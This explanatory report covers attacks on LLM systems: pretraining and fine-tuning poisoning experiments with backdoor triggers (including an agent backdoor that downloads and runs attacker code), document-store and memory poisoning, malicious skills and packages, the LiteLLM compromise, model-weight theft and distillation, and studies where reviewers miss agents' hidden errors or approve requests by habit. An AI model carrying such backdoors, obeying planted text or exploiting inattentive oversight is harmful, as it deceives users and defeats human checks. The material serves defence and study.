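In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on pretraining poisoning, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al.). They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights.

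The researchers wanted to implant a backdoor that made a model write gibberish when a trigger appeared in its prompt. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens.

They planted 100, 250 or 500 such documents and held that number constant while they increased the size of the model and the amount of clean text. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing power, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount for their size, and ran every combination three times.

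The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models.

Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. The number would rise with each larger model, so developers could hope that the volume of data would dilute any poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, volume gives no protection, and a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents. Filters also have to be extremely good, because one that removes 99% of an attacker's 25,000 documents still leaves 250 in the data.

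The experiment has important limits. Gibberish is easy to teach and does little damage, and 13 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic argued that the finding helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Graf and colleagues' estimate suggests that this difficulty is real but that a persistent attacker can overcome it.

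### Backdoors that make an agent act

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server, and the attacker could replace that program at any time.

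One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". An ordinary request from an Anthropic employee could include such a path, so the attacker would not have to do anything more once the agent was in use. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule in plain prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix, and did not look like chatbot conversations.

With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model issued the attacker's command in about half of all attempts. Given 32 attempts at each request, it did so at least once for 92.7% of requests. Fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoor.

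However, 0.1% of this training text was about half a million documents. With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs. With 2,500 documents and a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of requests. Hu and colleagues ran each of these smaller tests only once, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, 250 documents were enough for a backdoor that produces gibberish but not for this one, so a trainer should not present 250 as enough for every backdoor.

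Studies disagree on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that they were when the same share of the data was poisoned. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one of two competing companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. After fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The two studies tested different behaviours and used only small models, so neither trend is a safe guide to today's leading models.

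### Fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data for two existing models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The backdoor made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A company therefore can't count on protecting a model by adding more clean data.

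Developers often get such examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about how practical this would be. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own support conversations also lets customers write part of the training data.

A fine-tuning set can be small enough for people to check by reading. If 250 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, someone who reads 200 at random has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one. They still have to recognise it, which is easier with gibberish than with a subtly wrong answer. If a pretraining collection of 100 million documents contained 250 poisoned ones, someone who read 10,000 at random would have only about a 2.5% chance of seeing any.

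### Document stores and memory

Poisoning a document store requires no model training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. The planted text has to resemble the expected question closely enough for the search to select it and also contain the false answer, so the attacker must choose the question in advance.

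Unlike indirect prompt injection, this attack does not need to give the model any instructions. Somebody with access to the contracts folder could add a few documents with the wrong penalty for late delivery, and the company's chatbot would report the wrong penalty. A filter that looks for injected instructions would not catch these documents, because they contain none.

Researchers have also implanted backdoors through an agent's long-term memory, as Hu and colleagues mention in their overview of earlier work. A single injection can persist in memory. Suppose an agent reads an email claiming that the printing firm has a new bank account, and saves this as a fact. Even if an employee deletes the email, the note stays, and later sessions load it with no sign that it came from a stranger.

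System operators can reduce this risk by having the application store the source and date with every note and ask for confirmation before saving anything from outside material. End-users can review the notes from time to time if the product shows them.

### Model files, tool servers and skills

Model weights are only numbers, but some file formats for storing them can also carry program code. The best-known is Python's pickle format, which developers have long used for models. Opening a pickle file can run commands that its author put there, before anyone uses the model. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of them. Some models also come with their own scripts, which the loading program will run if the developer allows it. Developers should prefer formats that cannot carry code and open anything else on an isolated machine. A safe format does not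 protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

Agents add two more kinds of component, tool servers and skills. A tool server is a program that offers an agent functions, such as searching a calendar. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular type of task. Any code in them runs with the permissions the user or operator has granted. Their descriptions and instructions also enter the model's context, so a malicious supplier can use them for prompt injection. An update can make a tool harmful after the security team has approved it. Staff should therefore need the same approval for a skill as for a program, even when the skill contains only text.

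### Package names that a model invented

Programmers build software largely from packages, ready-made components that they download from public registries. When an LLM writes code, it sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. As *PackMonitor* (2026) explains, attackers can collect the names that popular models often invent and register their own packages under those names. A programmer who then follows the model's recommendation installs the attacker's code. The usual advice to check for typing errors doesn't help, because the programmer hasn't misspelled anything. A coding agent with permission to install packages may make the same mistake with nobody watching.

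According to *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), Spracklen and colleagues found in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025) that how often language models invent package names depends on the model, its size and the programming language.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports newer figures for eight models. Without any defence, the models invented 24.7% of Python package names on average, and adding retrieval reduced this to 11.5%. These averages include very small models, one of which invented almost half of its names, so they probably overstate the risk with a leading model. Attackers can exploit invented names, but these figures are little guide to how often they do.

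Before installing an unfamiliar package, a developer should check that it has a history, a known maintainer and other users. This check is simple but easy to skip. A package's presence in the registry doesn't show that it is safe, because the attacker may have put it there. Companies can also limit both developers and agents to installing packages from an approved list.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

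Attackers can also tamper with a package that people already trust. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many suppliers through one interface. Developers typically install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran as part of their automated build process. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces the compromise to an automated workflow that an attacker abused to get into Trivy. A report quoted in Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* dates the first theft of an access token to 28 February. Aqua, the company behind Trivy, repaired the visible damage, but the attackers kept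 some access.

The events of 24 March took less than three hours. The first four times below come from a timeline by the security company Integrity360, and the last follows from PyPI's figures. All times are in UTC.

- **10:39** The attackers use a stolen PyPI token to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7.
- **10:52** They publish version 1.82.8, which adds a file that Python runs every time it starts, even if the program never uses LiteLLM.
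- **11:48** Researchers at the company FutureSearch discover the malware after it crashes one of their machines.
- **12:44** The attackers flood the public warning thread with spam and use a maintainer's account to close it.
- **About 13:11** PyPI blocks the package.

The malware searched each machine for passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to a web domain that imitated LiteLLM's own. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) had earlier reported over 40,000. Neither figure is a count of victims, since one company's automated systems may download a package many times.

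The accounts also differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably better because PyPI runs the registry, and LiteLLM itself advised anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 that day to check their systems.

Whether a company got the malware depended largely on whether it had pinned the package, meaning that it had told its systems to install one exact version. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made image were safe because it pinned its components. Other companies got the malware without having chosen LiteLLM, because an agent framework or tool server they used installed the package.

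As with the malicious PyTorch component of 2022, the attackers needed no trick against a language model.

### Why poisoning comes to light late

FutureSearch noticed the LiteLLM malware because a programming error made the malware start copies of itself until the machine stopped working. The security company Trend Micro believes better-written malware would have gone unnoticed. A poisoned model is unlikely to crash anything. It may behave normally for months until the trigger appears, and a wrong answer then looks like an ordinary language-model mistake.

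Standard tests do little to reveal a poisoned model. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. None of the poisoned agents issued the attacker's command on a standard set of ordinary tasks. Even a test for the backdoor itself can easily miss it if the developer runs the test only before fine-tuning. With the file-path trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for only 2.9% of requests after pretraining, but for 55.9% after the first stage of fine-tuning, which taught it the format of a conversation.

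Poisoned document stores are easier to investigate, as long as the application records which documents it retrieved for each answer. An employee who doubts an answer can then open those documents and see who added them.

### What data custodians and developers can do

Custodians should record where each item came from, who added it and when. If the printing firm discovers in June that someone took over its mail account in March, the custodian can then find everything that has arrived from that account since March. Without these records, the custodian would have to either trust the whole store or rebuild it.

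A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Developers should compare the hash of a model, dataset or package with one that the supplier published through a separate channel. For datasets that consist of web addresses, checking each page against a hash of its original content would reveal that a new owner had changed the page, but it would also reject many pages that changed for harmless reasons. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the original hash was calculated, but not that the file was clean at that point, so the check would not have caught a Wikipedia edit that made it into the official snapshot.

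For packages, PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every component. It warns that the common command "pip freeze" does not produce a lock file, because it records versions without hashes. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that blocks any package published within a set period, such as the last three days. Either measure would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions on 24 March. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so developers need a way to let those through, and it relies on somebody else examining new versions during the delay.

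Few people need write access to a document store that a chatbot treats as authoritative. The store's custodian can let everyone suggest documents but have a named person approve them, and can keep material from outsiders in a separate store. These controls take work, and staff will look for ways around them if approval takes a week.

Finally, to return to a known good state, the organisation needs an earlier copy of the document store and the agent's memory, the previous version of the model, and a list of package versions that worked. Developers should keep the fine-tuning data too, so that they can remove bad examples and train again. After the attack, LiteLLM compared its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the original source code and published their hashes, which gave customers a version they could safely go back to. Anyone who had installed a malicious version also had to replace every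 password and key on the affected machine, because going back to a safe version did not undo the theft.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to limit and check what an agent does than to rely on clean training data, which nobody can guarantee. Limiting and checking the agent also helps against prompt injection. An agent that can't download and run programs from unknown servers can't carry out the attack the researchers built, whatever its model learned in training.

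## How are models stolen, and which staff can prevent it?

Attackers can steal a model by taking the file that contains its weights or by training another model on its answers. Taking the file requires access to the developer's machines. Researchers and engineers have that access, and a recruiter can unknowingly help the wrong person get it. Copying a model through its answers requires only customer accounts, so the staff who vet customers and watch the query logs are best placed to stop it.

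### What a thief gains from the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs computers to run the model and has to know how its layers fit together, but the weights themselves may reveal this structure. Nobody monitors how the thief uses the model, and the restrictions on the developer's own service no longer apply.

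RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024.

Many companies run models whose weights the developer has published, so they have no reason to guard their copies. But if a company fine-tunes such a model on its own support conversations, the new model may reproduce parts of them. The company should guard the new weights as carefully as the conversations.

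### Thirty-eight ways to reach a model

RAND lists 38 routes that an attacker could use to steal a model, in nine categories.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a fault in the login software |
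| Bypassing the security system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Writing a prompt that makes the system run code |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping |
| Physical access | 7 | Leaving a malicious device on the premises |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a supplier with access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting an accomplice hired |

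Only five of the routes are specific to AI, and two of those five copy a model through its answers. Most of the others would be familiar to any security team. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and all staff can learn not to use a cable they found on a desk.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts and asked them to estimate how feasible each route was for different kinds of attacker. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on break-ins, suppliers and human spies. Most said the AI-specific routes were very uncertain. They generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. The catalogue is therefore a good checklist, but it doesn't measure how often attackers use each route against AI developers.

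### Security levels and what they ask of staff

The same report describes five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it. A system at the highest level, SL5, should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The table shows the other four levels.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it adds for staff |
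|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Regular compulsory training for everyone, lessons on configuration errors, and drills |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | An insider-threat programme, a scheme for reporting risks, and awareness that the company monitors work with the weights |
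| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | A ban on devices near the weight store, and detailed logs of everyone who enters |

SL2 is mainly good ordinary security, applied everywhere. It does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level. A company can therefore train everyone every year, pass its reviews, and still have little protection against one of its own engineers.

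At SL3, the company lets fewer people access the weights. Those who keep access work through software that lets them use the model but makes the weights hard to copy. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. These controls make work noticeably less convenient for researchers, although most of their work does not require unrestricted access to the weights.

RAND presents the levels as a starting point for security teams and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

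### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to send it out:

- At 1 gigabit per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
- At 10 megabits per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days.

An intruder who starts when the office closes can finish the same evening on the faster connection, while the slower one gives the security team more than a week to notice. A developer therefore has good reason to limit the traffic leaving the machines that store its weights. RAND includes such a limit at SL4 and calls for hardware to enforce it, because an intruder with an administrator's password could switch off a limit set in software.

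The limit on outgoing data has to cover all the machines together, or the thief can use several connections at once. A thief can also compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, which halves the time but usually makes the model somewhat worse. The limit also has to leave room for the answers the model sends to customers. A popular service producing a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, would need 32 megabits per second, which is enough to copy out a terabyte in less than three days. A limit therefore works best when the company keeps the weights apart from the machines that communicate with customers, and when somebody responds to alarms at weekends.

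Researchers have to plan around such a limit, because they can't move a model to another data centre on the day they need it and a colleague has to approve the transfer. People with a deadline will be tempted to ask for a permanent exception or keep a spare copy somewhere with fewer controls, which is one of the 38 routes. Showing them how the limit turns two hours into nine days may help them see that it isn't just bureaucracy. Whoever approves an exception should ask where the file is going and when the exception ends. Anyone who finds a forgotten copy, even their own, should be able to report it without getting into trouble.

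### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took documents and no model weights, so a limit on traffic would not have stopped him. He took more than 14,000 pages, according to The Wire China, a news site that followed his trial. Even if those files came to two gigabytes, sending them at 10 megabits per second would take less than half an hour.

The documents described the data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models. They covered the design of its own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Ding had permission to read them because he worked on that software.

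The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) and the trial record give this sequence:

- **May 2022 to May 2023.** Ding copies text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the Notes program on his work laptop, turns the notes into PDF files and uploads them to a personal account. He also accepts a post as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and spends five months in China without telling Google about the job.
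- **November 2023.** He presents his own new company to investors in Beijing.
- **2 December.** He uploads more files while in China, and this time Google notices.
- **8 December.** He tells a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his work and has no plans to leave. He signs a statement that he has deleted everything, and the investigator closes the case.
- **26 December.** He resigns.
- **About 29 December.** Someone outside Google tells the company about the presentation in Beijing. Google locks his laptop, searches its logs and finds the earlier uploads.

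Google had software that monitored uploads, but a member of its security team testified that Ding's method of copying removed the details the software relied on, such as the author's name and the folder a document came from. The software tracked six million uploads and downloads a day, according to The Wire China. If it had wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, the security team would have had 600 false alarms to check every day.

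While Ding was in China, an intern scanned his badge at a Google entrance on three days in December. The U.S. Department of Justice describes an automatic alert for when an employee's badge and laptop appear in different places. But The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that the files were personal notes, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone or opened them after the upload. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, and that the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would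 benefit the Chinese government.

The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison and called his conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

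### Guarding know-how

RAND's 2024 report did not cover the kind of asset that Ding's files belong to. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, covers part of this category. It applies the same approach to the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems, listing 44 routes of attack and again defining five levels.

Weights are one very large file, while know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A competitor may learn something valuable from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartmentalisation, in which each person sees only the part they need and few people know the whole.

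This makes research harder, because researchers often solve problems by hearing what other teams have tried. The lower levels mostly extend security practices that companies already use. The highest two could require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights justify such measures. A company that applied them to everything would probably slow its research badly.

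### What the people around an insider can do

Google already trained its staff, when they joined and periodically afterwards, to protect its secrets. Ding had also signed a code of conduct with the same message. More reminders of the rules would probably have made little difference to him, but training could have helped several people around him.

**Colleagues** need to know that small favours can hide a theft. The intern who scanned Ding's badge testified that she did not know why he was in China, and that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring office attendance. The favour would have looked to her like help with an unpopular rule. A course can explain that the security team uses badge records to check where people are, and that a false record can hide the use of a stolen account as well as a colleague's dishonesty.

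**Investigators and managers** should check the logs before they accept an explanation. The records of Ding's earlier uploads already existed on 8 December, when he signed his statement. A manager who receives a resignation should tell the security team so it can review what the person has copied in recent months.

**Recruiters** can learn from the way Ding got into a Chinese start-up programme, which asked him for references. Prosecutors said he gave the name of a Google vice-president who had never met him, with an email address that Ding had created. He downloaded a voice-changing program the day before the referee was due to take a phone call. It is unclear whether the call took place, but the programme accepted him. A recruiter can defeat this trick by reaching the referee through the employer's main telephone number. RAND lists placing a candidate inside the company as one route to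 model theft, so recruiters at an AI developer need this training even if they never touch a model. A course based only on ETSI's four groups, which sort people by their dealings with AI systems, could easily miss recruiters.

Honest employees also need to know what they may keep. People often take notes at work and expect to use their experience in their next job. Ding himself wrote to the head of the first start-up that Google's documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once someone had left. A company should tell employees that they may not take notes copied from confidential documents when they leave, and that the same rule covers text they paste into an outside chatbot.

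### The risk of suspecting people by nationality

A course built around the Ding case could teach employees to distrust their Chinese colleagues. This worry has a recent basis in the China Initiative, under which US prosecutors brought a series of mostly unsuccessful cases against academics of Chinese origin. Rights groups criticised these cases, and the government ended the programme in 2022. Law360's *USA v. Ding* records that the judge rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent from his trial.

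Nationality is also a poor warning sign. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees who were born in China, and one of them is a thief. Anyone who suspects the whole group is wrong about 1,999 people and overlooks every thief born elsewhere. The innocent employees may leave, or stop reporting problems because they expect to be blamed. The signs that could have exposed Ding, regardless of his birthplace, were uploads to a personal account, an undisclosed second job and the use of his badge while he was abroad.

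Companies should take the risk from foreign governments seriously. The FBI has warned that Chinese talent programmes encourage people to steal technology, and Ding applied to one. A company can address this risk with rules and training that apply to everyone. It can ask all employees to declare outside jobs and funding, and teach them how someone might try to bribe or blackmail them. Google limited network access for any employee who travelled to certain countries, whatever their nationality. Employees under pressure from a government also need somebody they can tell without becoming suspects.

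A training slide that calls Ding a Chinese spy would now be wrong, because the court threw out those convictions.

### How distillation copies a model's abilities

An outsider can copy much of what a model does without reaching any of its files. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher:

1. The developer chooses the abilities it wants, such as programming, and writes or collects a large set of prompts that call for them.
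2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It removes bad answers, for example by running each piece of code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers when given the same prompts.

In the last step, the student reads a prompt and the first part of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then changes the student's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

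loss = −Σ ln *p*(next token of the teacher's answer)

The teacher's next token adds 2.3 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 10%, but only 0.5 once training raises that probability to 60%. After training on enough answers, the student tends to respond as the teacher would, at least to questions like those in the set. It does not acquire the teacher's weights, and may have far fewer of its own. The developer needs a reasonably capable model to start with.

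Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a widely used and legitimate method. A competitor who distils another developer's model uses the same technique, and the dispute is about permission.

### Recovering part of the weights

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack that recovered one layer of weights by exploiting how an LLM scores possible tokens.

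Before an LLM chooses a token, it has a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is its width. The last layer, a table of weights called *W*, turns this list *x* into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

*z* = *Wx*

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while the width *h* is only a few thousand. Whatever the prompt, the list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* columns of *W*. The attacker collects lists until every new one can be calculated from the earlier ones. This happens once there are *h* independent lists, so counting them reveals the width. The same lists also determine *W*, except for a change of coordinates that can't be worked out from the scores.

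The cost of the attack depends on what the service shows its customers. For a model with a width of 4,096, the attacker needs at least 4,097 complete lists of token scores. If the service shows scores for only the few most likely tokens, the attacker must piece together each list from many queries, which costs more and is easier to notice. Developers who design the query interface should therefore ask whether customers need the scores. Hiding the scores does little against distillation, which needs only the text of the answers.

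### The campaigns that Anthropic alleged

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These counts are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accused. They also don't show how many of the answers were used in training or how much the other models improved.

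The Next Web reported that by August 2026 the White House had accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

It is less clear whether such copying is theft. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had alleged a violation of corporate law, but in the statement Fortune quotes, Anthropic describes a breach of its terms of service and regional access restrictions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) also describes it as a breach of terms.

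Those who call training a model on another model's answers theft can point to the false accounts and to the investment that the copier avoids. Others can argue that the developer still has its model and that the copier collected answers available to any customer. In Ding's case, the defence lawyers told the jury that prosecutors had to prove the information was secret, protected, and valuable because it was secret. That is much easier to argue for an internal chip design than for answers a chatbot gives to the public. Setting up thousands of accounts under false pretences may be a separate wrong, however a court rules on the training.

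Staff can close an account for breaching the terms without settling this question first. They should call it a breach of the terms when talking to customers and journalists until the lawyers say otherwise.

### Vetting customers and reading query logs

Anthropic's totals average about 670 exchanges per account. A programmer who uses a coding assistant all day might well reach that within a few weeks. A limit on queries per account, which RAND's benchmark includes at SL3, would therefore do little against a campaign spread over this many accounts.

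Analysts who monitor query logs have to look for accounts that may be controlled by the same person or group. These accounts might share a payment card, open within minutes of one another or send prompts that follow the same template. Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Students on a university course may open 200 accounts in an afternoon, and a company comparing suppliers may send thousands of similar test questions. Analysts should therefore be able to slow an account down and ask the customer about it before blocking it. Query logs also contain customers' confidential text, so it is better to start with the number and timing of queries and open the conversations only when those look suspicious.

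Staff who vet customers can act before a customer sends the first query. They should confirm that the company exists, find out who will use the account if the buyer is a reseller, and check whether the expected volume fits the stated purpose. A salesperson on commission has little reason to question a very large order, so someone else should decide whether to approve the sale. Vetting has to be stricter when a customer will run the model on its own machines, because the customer will then hold the weights and the developer will depend on the customer's security to protect them.

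Vetting staff and log analysts also need to see each other's information. Suppose a customer signs up to run a help desk for a furniture shop and then sends nothing but difficult mathematics and programming problems. The analyst sees only heavy use unless the vetting team has recorded what the customer said the account was for.

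## What can go wrong when staff use chatbots and give agents access?

Much of the harm around LLMs happens without an attacker. An employee can disclose a confidential contract by asking a chatbot to shorten it, or lose a mailbox because an agent misinterpreted its task. When an attacker is involved, for instance through an injected instruction, the damage still depends on what information staff have pasted in, which outputs they have believed, and which systems they have connected.

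### Where pasted text goes

Suppose the employee who handles the printing firm's contract pastes it into a chatbot on a personal account and asks for a shorter version. The text goes to the chatbot supplier's servers and normally stays in the chat history until the employee deletes it. The supplier may keep a copy for some time afterwards, to investigate misuse or because a court requires it. Its staff or contractors may read some conversations, such as those an automatic filter has flagged. Depending on the account's settings, the supplier may also train later models on the conversation.

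When a contract is stored in a private chatbot account, anyone who takes over the account can read it, and the company can't delete it or even know that it exists. This is a more ordinary risk than the one people tend to worry about most, which is that the model will be trained on the contract. A single contract is unlikely to reappear word for word in a model's answers, because models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data.

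Many chatbots can also turn a conversation into a web page that anyone with the link can open. In 2025 search engines listed ChatGPT conversations whose users had ticked an option to make them discoverable, and OpenAI withdrew the option. In the best-known leak through a chatbot, Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT in 2023, and the company responded by restricting such tools.

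A company account changes several of these risks. The table shows common terms, but terms vary by supplier and can change, so somebody has to read the current contract.

| | Private consumer account | Company account |
|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | Often allowed unless the user switches it off | Usually ruled out by the contract |
| Storage | The user and the supplier decide how long | The company can often set a period |
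| When the employee leaves | The conversations go too | The company can close the account |
| After a mistake | The company may never learn what the employee pasted | The company can often check the logs |

Even when staff use a company account, the text still leaves the company. The printing firm's contract may forbid the company to share it with outsiders at all, and on some products, clicking the feedback button sends the supplier the whole conversation.

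### Why staff use tools that nobody approved

Most employees who use an unapproved chatbot are trying to get their work done. The company may offer no chatbot, or one that is clearly worse than the one on their phone. The IT department may take a month to approve a new tool, and someone with a deadline tonight will not wait that long. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One said that people who don't use AI fall behind those who do, and another admitted to accepting lower quality when rushed.

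Employees may not realise that they are using a language model. A browser extension that corrects emails or a program that transcribes meetings can send text to an outside supplier just as a chatbot does, and an approved program can gain an AI feature in an update.

It is hard to know how common this is. Polls rely on people admitting that they broke a rule, and some of the companies that publish them sell software for blocking AI tools. Network logs are better evidence, but they miss an employee who photographs a document with a private phone. A log of visits doesn't show whether someone pasted a contract or asked for a recipe. A strict ban can reduce the use that logs record by pushing people onto their phones.

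### Errors that look fine

Employees also have to judge the output they get. Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people check an agent's work. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six programming tasks each. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks. Its code for two others contained an error that automatic checks caught, and its code for the remaining two contained an error that the checks missed. The participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions.

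Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A colleague's assurance that an agent's work is fine is therefore weak evidence. Time was a better sign, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others. When they fixed the error, they also spent a smaller share of that time typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, so a manager can't measure oversight by counting clicks.

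Programming skill seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors, while the six beginners fixed 17%. But Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between success and experience with AI agents, so a company shouldn't assume that its most experienced agent users are the most careful.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the agent had openly failed in the previous task, but 1 of 11 when it had done one task correctly since the failure. These numbers are too small to show how quickly attention fades, though they fit one interviewee's description of checking an AI's work at first and then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing a good job.

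Nobody had disguised the errors in this experiment. An attacker who manipulates an assistant's answer wants it to look right, so people may well catch fewer than 39% of such answers. But a programmer who will have to maintain the code has more reason to check it than a volunteer in a laboratory.

Showing people more of what an agent did does not ensure that they will catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, reports that participants missed small but important errors in a detailed display of the agent's steps.

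It is usually best to check a chatbot's answer against something that doesn't depend on the chatbot. If it reports that a contract sets a 2% penalty for late delivery, the employee can read the clause in the contract. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure only produces more text from the same model and the same context.

### Approval by habit

Many agents ask for permission before they act, so the person who clicks "approve" is a safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that after many requests, users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stop looking closely at what they approve. They can also switch off the requests altogether, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

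According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one in 500 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.8% of all requests.

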